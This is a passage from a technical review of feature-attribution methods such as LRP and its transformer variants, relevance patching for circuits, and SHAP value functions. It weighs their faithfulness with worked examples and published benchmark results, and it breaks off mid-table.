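The analysis starts with a network that has one hidden layer of random weights. For a given image, the active neurons are those whose weights point in roughly the same direction as the image. If enough neurons are active, a method that adds up only their positive signals produces a result that looks like the image. This explains why random weights can produce a recognisable bird. In a trained VGG-16, the maps lose background details such as leaves and branches but keep the bird's edges, which suggests that the upper layers filter out the background.

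Zheng and colleagues also test the rank-one explanation. They argue that if it were correct, no change to the upper layers should alter the maps. When they deleted most of the weights there, for example by keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer, the maps lost much more of their content than they did with random weights. So α1β0 does not ignore every possible change, but this is weak evidence against the theorem, because deleting nearly all the connections also removes most of the mixing that the theorem depends on, as in the example with the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

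In another experiment, they started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% of active neurons or the weakest 10%. When they started from high layers, the maps were the same. Zheng and colleagues cite this as evidence against Binder and colleagues' argument that strongly active neurons keep dominating after randomisation. However, the rank-one theorem predicts this result, since the starting vector no longer matters after enough layers.

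The new reading may fairly describe what α1β0 maps show, and it could help check whether the network has discarded the background. But anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that the numbers are contributions to a particular output.

### The deep Taylor justification

LRP's supporters have often cited deep Taylor decomposition as a mathematical basis for α1β0. This method treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and looks for a nearby root point, where the function is zero. Each input's score is its distance from the root point multiplied by the slope. The scores add up to the neuron's relevance because the function is linear between the root point and the actual inputs.

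The trouble is that a neuron has many root points. For max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), any point with x₁ = x₂ will do:

| Root point | Scores | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −1) | Basic LRP |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | α1β0 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | w² rule, which uses the closest root point |
| (3, 3) | (0, 2) | No standard rule |

All four pairs of scores add up to 2, but they differ in which input is more important and even in the sign of x₂'s score. Requiring the root point to be a valid input, such as one with no negative values, rules out none of the four points.

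Sixt and Landgraf show that the problem gets worse when we repeat the procedure layer by layer. If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the method reduces to gradient × input, measured from the root point. This is the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the formula also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of movement can produce any explanation.

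The method also requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, but the standard rules don't guarantee this. In one counterexample, a tiny, untrained network with three layers, only 38.7% of the γ rule's root points had the same gradient as the input.

Given this critique, users can't rely on the derivation of α1β0 and need evidence from tests on their own type of network. The critique doesn't prove that every α1β0 map is wrong. For example, the rule gave the Shapley values for max(x₁, x₂).

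### Rewriting the network changes the map

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values in a network within a stable range during training. After training, such a layer only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. We can fold both steps into the neighbouring layer without changing the network's output, but this can completely change LRP's scores.

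Suppose a neuron computes x₂ − x₁ and a batch-normalisation layer multiplies the result by −1. At (x₁, x₂) = (3, 1), the neuron's value is −2 and the output is 2. The α1β0 rule sends all the relevance back to the neuron and then to x₂, the only input with a positive product there, so the scores are (0, 2). Merging the two steps into one neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ leaves the output unchanged, but the scores become (2, 0). Basic LRP gives (3, −1) in both cases.

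Sundararajan and colleagues explain the general cause of this dependence. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so when we multiply them together, the intermediate steps cancel out. LRP replaces derivatives with other ratios, which need not cancel. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites several earlier demonstrations of the dependence for both ReLU and batch-normalisation layers.

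The usual fix, called canonisation, merges each batch-normalisation layer into a neighbouring linear layer before LRP runs. If a neuron computes wx + b and the batch normalisation after it subtracts m, multiplies by s and adds t, the merged neuron has weight sw and bias s(b − m) + t. DenseNet, whose layers pass their outputs to many later ones, needs an extra step because a ReLU separates the batch normalisation from the layer it should be merged into.

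Pahde and colleagues tested canonisation on four networks. Their faithfulness score is the area over the curve in a deletion test that blurs regions, so higher is better:

| Network | α1β0 throughout | Composite with α1β0 | Composite with α2β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
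| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

Canonisation helped greatly on DenseNet, made no difference on ResNet-18, and hurt one composite on EfficientNet. It is a sensible default because it prevents an arbitrary choice in how the network is written from affecting the map. It doesn't make LRP implementation-invariant in general, since the earlier examples of equivalent networks with different scores contained no batch normalisation. Sarpong and Commey likewise limit implementation invariance to standard rules on certain types of network.

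### The risk of tuning rules on a test

To choose among the many possible combinations, Montavon and colleagues suggest starting with the standard rules and, if the maps are unsatisfactory, using pixel flipping to select better rules. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the choice with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the rules' parameters and keeps the values that score best on the chosen metrics.

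Pahde and colleagues tested 2,592 LRP settings on VGG-13, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided the network into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ in each, with and without canonisation. The best setting depended on the metric, with a different one for each of faithfulness, localisation and simplicity of the map. The only common result was that γ should be high in the lowest layers, where it reduces noise. How much the map depended on the class was mostly determined by γ in the fully connected layers, which supports the composite's use of a separate rule there.

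Tuning on a deletion test can therefore make LRP worse at explaining the choice between classes. On DenseNet, for example, canonisation raised the deletion score of α1β0 from 0.15 to 0.31, but it also raised the similarity between its maps for different classes from 0.75 to 0.89. Pahde and colleagues attribute such increases to maps that focus better on the object, which makes them more alike. That may be right, but a search based only on the deletion score would not penalise a map for ignoring the class.

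Choosing LRP rules by how their explanations look has a similar problem. Sixt and Landgraf quote advice from a 2019 overview of LRP to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This favors explanations that look plausible, and a smooth outline of the object can look plausible even when the last layers had no influence on the outline.

It is safer to choose the rules using one set of images and one test, then evaluate them on new images with a different test. Part of the best score among 2,592 settings will come from luck and from quirks of the metric, such as its fill value. Explaining the runner-up class as well takes only one more backward pass. If the two maps look the same, neither can show why the network preferred one class to the other.

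## Do LRP and SHAP stay faithful inside transformers and language models?

The LRP rules for convolutional networks assume that each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models, also multiply computed values by each other. If a network multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, to get 6, these rules can't divide the 6 between the inputs because neither one contributed a separate term to a sum. Researchers have proposed several rules for such products, and the choice of rule can greatly change a word's score.

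### Two ways to pass relevance through attention

A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers, called a vector. Its attention layers let each token draw information from other tokens. To do this, they compute a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The attention score sᵢ measures how well token i's key matches the query of the token that is drawing the information. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

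aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the poor performance of gradient × input in transformers mainly to attention and to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. A simplified version divides a number by the length of its vector, as in x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²). At (3, 4) the output is 0.6, but gradient × input gives (0.384, −0.384). These scores add up to zero because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the step becomes linear and the scores are (0.6, 0), which add up to the output.

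Ali and colleagues' method, now usually called CP-LRP, holds the scaling factor fixed in this way. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so all the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced a method that also takes account of how the network arrived at its attention weights. AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the value and half to the weight. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the attention scores:

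R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σₖ R(aₖ))

Finally, it divides each attention score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

A small example shows what each method misses. Suppose an attention layer reads two tokens with equal attention scores, and their values are the single numbers 4 and 0. Each token gets a weight of 0.5, so the output is 2. If we mask the second token, the first gets all the weight and the output rises to 4. The AttnLRP rows below add the relevance of each token's value to that of its attention score:

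| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| CP-LRP | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP, both attention scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, both attention scores 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

CP-LRP assigns the second token no relevance, although this token halves the output by drawing attention away from the first. AttnLRP captures this effect only in the last row. Raising both attention scores from 0 to 1 changes neither the weights nor the output, so the two AttnLRP rows differ because of the rule, not because of anything the layer does.

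AttnLRP also loses half of the output in this example. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that its softmax rule is the same as gradient × input and does not conserve relevance. They consider this defensible because a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all the attention scores are zero, so part of its output acts like a bias. Their argument is reasonable, but without conservation we can't read AttnLRP's scores as shares of the whole output.

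### The order of multiplication

Splitting products equally can also produce different attributions for networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* demonstrates this with y = x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). A network can compute this as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). In the first network, x₃ gets half of the 24, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second, x₁ gets half.

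| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Setting any of the inputs to zero makes the output zero, so there is no reason to score them differently. This is the same failure of implementation invariance as in convolutional networks, but here it comes from multiplication instead of ReLUs or batch normalisation. Holding one factor of every product fixed, as CP-LRP does, would not solve it either, because all 24 units would go to a single input, and which input got them would again depend on how someone wrote the network.

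The researchers then tested AttnLRP on two small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks used linear attention, a variant without the softmax, so multiplying the queries, keys and values gives the same result whichever multiplication is done first. The two networks shared their weights and computed the same function, but AttnLRP's scores for one had a correlation of only 0.79 with its scores for the other. AttnLRP's scores also had almost no correlation with leave-one-out for either network (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave the two networks identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still fail to predict the effect of removing a pixel.

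In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The experiment shows that the rule can depend on arbitrary details of the computation, but not that this causes large errors in the language models people use.

### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

For a more realistic test, the researchers used BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used two datasets: SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which consists of longer reviews. They masked one token at a time and compared the change in the output with each method's scores. They also ran deletion tests, removing the least relevant tokens first in one run and the most relevant first in another, and calculated the difference between the results. A higher difference is better. Attention Rollout, one of the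 methods compared, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and leaves out the rest of the network.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion difference | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
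| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP predicts the effect of masking a single token much better than AttnLRP does. The researchers attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation largely to its softmax rule, which relies on a derivative and so can miss the large effect of removing a token from the softmax.

AttnLRP leads CP-LRP by 0.04 on SST's deletion difference, but this means little because changing the rule in one of the twelve layers moved the score nearly five times as far. When the researchers used AttnLRP's softmax rule in the first layer and CP-LRP's approach in the other eleven, the deletion difference rose to 0.98. The correlation with leave-one-out also peaked for a mixture, at 0.55, with AttnLRP in layers 1 to 6 and CP-LRP in layers 7 to 12. The researchers chose these mixtures after seeing the results, so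 the mixtures would need testing on other models before anyone recommended them.

The bottom row of the table gives reason to doubt leave-one-out as the reference. On the deletion difference, it does slightly worse than both LRP methods on SST and less than half as well on IMDB. This is probably the same weakness we saw with max(x₁, x₂). If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", masking either word alone may change the model's output little. Long reviews contain more such repetition. The IMDB comparison also mixes two units, because leave-one-out masked single tokens while the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens.

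Leave-one-out is the right reference for what would happen without a particular word, and the SST result is good evidence that CP-LRP answers this question better than AttnLRP. But leave-one-out is a poor measure of how several words jointly contribute to a prediction, so the low correlations on IMDB don't show that LRP is wrong there. The researchers warn that masking can create unnatural inputs, and that they tested only BERT and small linear-attention networks, with a limited set of LRP rules.

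### Relevance assigned to word positions

Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so transformers also need to encode each token's position. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many newer language models, including the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, instead rotate each token's queries and keys by an angle that depends on its position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that existing LRP methods lose the relevance of token positions. Suppose one number in a token's input vector is 4, of which 3 comes from the word and 1 from its position. If this number has a relevance of 8, the usual rule for sums gives 6 to the word and 2 to the position. A method that reports only the word's share loses the other 2, so its scores no longer add up to the output. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a word together with its position.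 In models that rotate queries and keys, it collects relevance for the position in every layer, taking half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to each rotated query and key.

They compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP, and with a version that uses only the position scores, by masking tokens in order of relevance. The figures below are areas under one of their test curves, where higher is better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position scores only | PA-LRP |
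|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, predicting the next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP is best in every row, though its lead in the last row is tiny. On three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, it did better in every test that removed the least relevant patches first, but did worse in half of the tests that removed the most relevant patches first, by up to about 1.2 points.

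The strong results for position scores alone surprised Bakish and colleagues, but these results don't prove that the models relied so heavily on word order. In models with rotated queries and keys, a token's position score is computed from the relevance of its query and key, which also depend on the token's meaning. The score may mostly measure how much relevance passed through that token's attention scores. Masking a token removes both its word and its position, so the test can't separate their effects. Moving a word to another place in the sentence would test more directly whether its position matters.

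PA-LRP's gain also depends on how it adds up the scores. It keeps a separate position score for each layer and sums only the positive parts. Without this step, its result on film reviews falls from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. But discarding the negative parts means the final scores no longer add up to the output, even though PA-LRP was proposed mainly to fix this loss of conservation. The evidence supports PA-LRP as a somewhat better way to rank tokens, but not as a complete account of what positions contribute.

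### Comparing methods and choosing rules

Developers of attribution methods usually report that their own method is best. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and image transformers. Arras and colleagues list separate evaluations in which CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit each ranked first, and note that nobody had yet compared ALTI-Logit with the two LRP methods.

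ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP scores are hard to compare because they measure different things. ALTI-Logit divides an output among the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks, which are the ordinary neural-network layers between them. It traces the attention blocks' share back to the input tokens but doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' share any further. For an output of 10, it might give 6 to the tokens and 4 to the feed-forward blocks, while CP-LRP would pass all 10 back to the tokens if the model had no bias terms. The two methods would therefore give a token different scores even if both worked perfectly.

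To compare them, Arras and colleagues built a test from real sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two verb forms, such as "likes" and "like", and check how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject. Using the difference removes evidence that supports both forms equally. Like the tests that use boxes around objects, this one assumes that the model relies on the marked part of the input, here the subject.

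A study of biological models shows how the choice of rules can become part of the evaluation. Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, explained how transformers identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. One family of models, Cell2Sentence, consists of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. The other, scGPT, represents each gene's name and activity level together. The researchers compared explanations by the deletion difference, where higher is better:

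| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

LRP ranks first on all three models, but the researchers used the same measure to choose its rules for each model. They chose the AttnLRP rule for Pythia and scGPT, fixed attention weights for Gemma 2, and different rules for some of the other layers. Integrated Gradients had no comparable tuning in this table, though its results can depend heavily on the baseline. On Pythia, the two methods' scores are so close that tuning could explain the gap. Both versions of LRP lead by much more on the other two models, so tuning is unlikely to explain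 the whole difference there.

Jafari and colleagues also tested LRP on a model that predicts how a cell changes when a gene is disturbed. When they removed the input that identifies the disturbed gene, the correlation between predicted and observed changes fell from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model needed this input. The relevance that LRP had assigned to it agreed well with how much the outputs changed, with a rank correlation of 0.814 when signs were ignored. Switching between the two attention rules, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.946 and 0.999 in two versions of the analysis. The large disagreement between the two rules in BERT therefore doesn't occur in every transformer.

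Position also complicates the Cell2Sentence results. Relevance was concentrated on the genes at the start of the list, which are also the most active, so the researchers could not tell whether the models used them for their biological meaning or their position.

Some researchers now use LRP scores to change a model's behaviour as well as to explain it. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, tried to make models that answer questions about images less likely to describe objects that aren't there. For each new token, they adjusted the model's keys and values so that AttnLRP assigned more relevance to the image and less to the text. With LLaVA-1.5, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. In image captions, the share of sentences that mentioned a non-existent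 object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

This shows that AttnLRP's scores carry useful information about how much the model relies on the image, but it is only indirect evidence that the scores are faithful. The adjustment changes the model itself, and it might work even if the scores for individual image patches were inaccurate, as long as raising their total increased the image's influence.

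### Using LRP to find circuits

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal components instead of its inputs. Researchers use these scores to look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a certain behaviour. A common test case is a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna".

The standard way to measure a component's role is activation patching. We run the model on this sentence and on a second one in which Anna gives the ball. We then run the first sentence again, replace one component's activity with its activity from the second run, and record how far the model's output shifts from "Anna" toward "Tom". This measures the effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component.

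Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activity by the output's gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient computed by LRP:

estimated effect = (patched activity − original activity) · LRP coefficient

Both versions need only two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP (relevance patching) holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, and treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant.

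The two estimates differ for SiLU, an activation function used in many language models. SiLU multiplies its input x by 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). RelP treats that factor as a constant, so the coefficient it uses is SiLU's output divided by SiLU's input. At x = 2, this coefficient is 0.88 and the gradient is 1.09.

| Change in x | True change in output | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
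| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The LRP coefficient is exact when the patch sets the activity to zero, but the gradient is more accurate for the change from 2 to 3. Neither is generally better on this function, so evidence for RelP has to come from tests on whole models.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts and eight language models, from Pythia (70 million parameters) to Qwen2 (7 billion). They measured how well the estimates from RelP and attribution patching correlated with the effects found by activation patching. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Its gains were smaller for the outputs of attention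 layers, perhaps because it treats attention weights as fixed and so misses any effect a component has on the attention weights in later layers.

This is stronger evidence than most deletion tests provide, because the researchers compared the estimates with measured effects of the same interventions. The activity they patched in also came from real sentences, so it was less artificial than a blacked-out image. However, a high correlation can come from getting a few very influential components right, and it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. Patching one component at a time also has the same weakness as leave-one-out when two components can replace each other.

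For a second test, they looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. They kept the components with the highest scores and replaced the activity of all the others with average values. The test then measures how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness of the circuit = (circuit − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

If the full model's preference for the correct verb is 4, and it falls to 0 when all activations are replaced by their averages and to 3 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness score is 0.75. RelP's circuits did about as well as those found by Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each explanation. About 100 features were enough for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

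All these tests used short, mostly template-based prompts with a known counterpart and a single token to predict. Jafari and colleagues leave longer, freely generated text to future work. RelP's results may also depend on the direction of the patch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts activity from the normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt and computes the coefficient on the altered one. In the SiLU example, RelP's estimate for the change from 2 to 0 is exact, at −1.76, but reversing the direction in this way gives an estimate of 1.00 when the true effect is 1.76. Two papers using RelP can therefore give the same component different scores.

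### SHAP scores for features inside a language model

The features in Pythia's circuits came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. One feature might respond mainly to insults, for example. Researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

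Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify the features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. The test had three steps:

1. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative.
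2. Use SHAP to score how much each feature contributes to the probe's prediction, and average the scores over 2,000 sentences.
3. Steer GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time, and measure the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

They ran it with a linear probe and with a small neural network, and compared the SHAP scores with the effects of steering for 116 features. "Importance" compares sizes without their signs, while "direction" keeps the signs:

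| Scores | Importance, rank correlation | Direction, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

SHAP scores weakly indicate which features have large effects, but not whether those features push GPT-2 toward "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's raw weights predict the direction much better, even though SHAP computes its scores from those same weights.

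The averaging explains much of this. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on one sentence is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity there and its average activity in a background sample. Averaged over many sentences, the score becomes the weight multiplied by the difference between two sample averages. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly chance, and the sign of the averaged score is almost no guide to whether the feature raises or lowers the probe's output. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and its average activity is 1.03 in the test sentences and 1.00 in the background, its score is 0.06. If the two averages were swapped, the score would be −0.06.

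Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that these scores predicted direction better than the averages did when the comparison included only active features, but their correlations with the measured effects were only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural-network probe. The averages predicted importance better for the neural-network probe (0.371 against 0.077), while the difference for the linear probe was not significant.

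A more basic mismatch, which the researchers chose deliberately, is that SHAP explains the probe while steering measures the effect on GPT-2. The SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, so they describe it correctly whatever happens in GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without having much influence on GPT-2's next word. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against using SHAP on a probe to find out what drives the language model, but not evidence that SHAP misrepresents the probe. A direct test of SHAP would apply it to GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

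The study also shows why agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence of faithfulness. On the neural-network probe, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than any method's correlation with the effects of steering. All three methods explained the same probe, so they could agree about it and still be wrong about GPT-2.

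In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect result gets 1, SHAP scored 0.792 when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, but none enough to stand out.

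## What should SHAP put in place of a missing feature?

Because a model can't run with features missing, SHAP has to fill them in before it can compute the payoff v(S) for a group S of known features. Researchers mainly use three value functions:

- The *baseline* version takes the missing values from one fixed reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- The *marginal* version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones and averages the outputs, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
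- The *conditional* version draws them only from cases that match the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal version can create impossible inputs. In a census-data example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), a person who has never married receives the entry "husband" from someone else's record. The conditional version avoids such combinations, but it requires knowing how the features depend on each other, which is hard to estimate. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

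### A feature that copies another

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. At the input (1, 1), the payoffs and scores are:

| Known features | Baseline of (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
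| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values (x₁, x₂)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so the conditional payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. x₂ therefore contributes 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Its score is the average, 0.25, even though the function never uses it.

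This is consistent with the proof that Shapley values meet the null player requirement. Janzing and colleagues point out that the proof concerns the value function, not the model, and the value function does depend on x₂.

The baseline scores depend on the reference input. With a reference input of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), both scores would be zero, because there would be no difference in output to explain.

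### The argument for marginal values

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional Shapley values still gave credit to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could make a model appear to use a feature that its developers had deliberately left out.

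They prefer the baseline version, which never gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. It also lets the user choose the comparison. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and often no choice is clearly right.

Sundararajan and Najmi also point out a mistake in SHAP's uniqueness theorem. The theorem's three properties don't single out Shapley values, because a method that always adds the features in one fixed order satisfies all three but gives different scores. With conditional payoffs and x₁ always first, the scores in the example above would be (0.5, 0). The theorem also needs symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that contribute equally to every group.

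Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values on causal grounds. A person's age may affect their income, but the model's output depends only on the numbers we enter, and we can change the number for age without changing the one for income. If we set one input by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so the average effect of setting it is the marginal payoff. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional payoffs, and the marginal payoffs their software used as an approximation were the correct ones.

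This argument is convincing if we want to know which inputs the program responds to, but the accompanying experiments add little. Janzing and colleagues tested linear functions and took the correct score for feature j to be its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Marginal scores came closer to this than conditional ones, as expected, because the formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear function.

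### The argument for staying near the data

Two models can make the same prediction for everyone in the data while using different features. In the example above, f = x₁ and g = x₂ always give the same output because the two features are always equal. The marginal scores are (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g, while the conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25) for both. If x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, a company could reduce the marginal score for sex to zero by switching from f to g, without changing anyone's outcome.

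Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, produced this effect with census records. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

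Neither result is a mistake, and a regulator may care about both. The marginal score shows that the new network no longer responds to the column for sex, while the conditional score shows that its predictions still carry much the same information about sex.

Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal scores can be wrong. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

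The marginal version fails here because SHAP creates an outlier when it combines a normal point near 0 with a normal point near 1, and the detector reacts to that outlier. Blacked-out pixels cause the same problem in deletion tests. However, the experiment's design favoured conditional values, because the researchers knew the exact distribution of their artificial data and didn't have to estimate it. They also based the correct answer on how they had generated the outliers, and didn't check it against the detector's inner workings.

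In another experiment, they trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional score in the original model. For an accurate model, conditional scores therefore describe how informative each feature is about the outcome. This information is useful, but it is largely about the data, and any other accurate model would get similar scores.

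### Objections to both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. For instance, if a dataset contains x₁, x₂ and their product x₃ = x₁x₂, almost every marginal sample that changes only x₃ violates that equation. Conditional values avoid this problem, but they require a model of how the features are related, and they change when someone adds a redundant feature.

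To see the effect of a redundant feature, let f = AB, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. At (1, 1), the conditional scores are 0.375 each. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B:

| Features in the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
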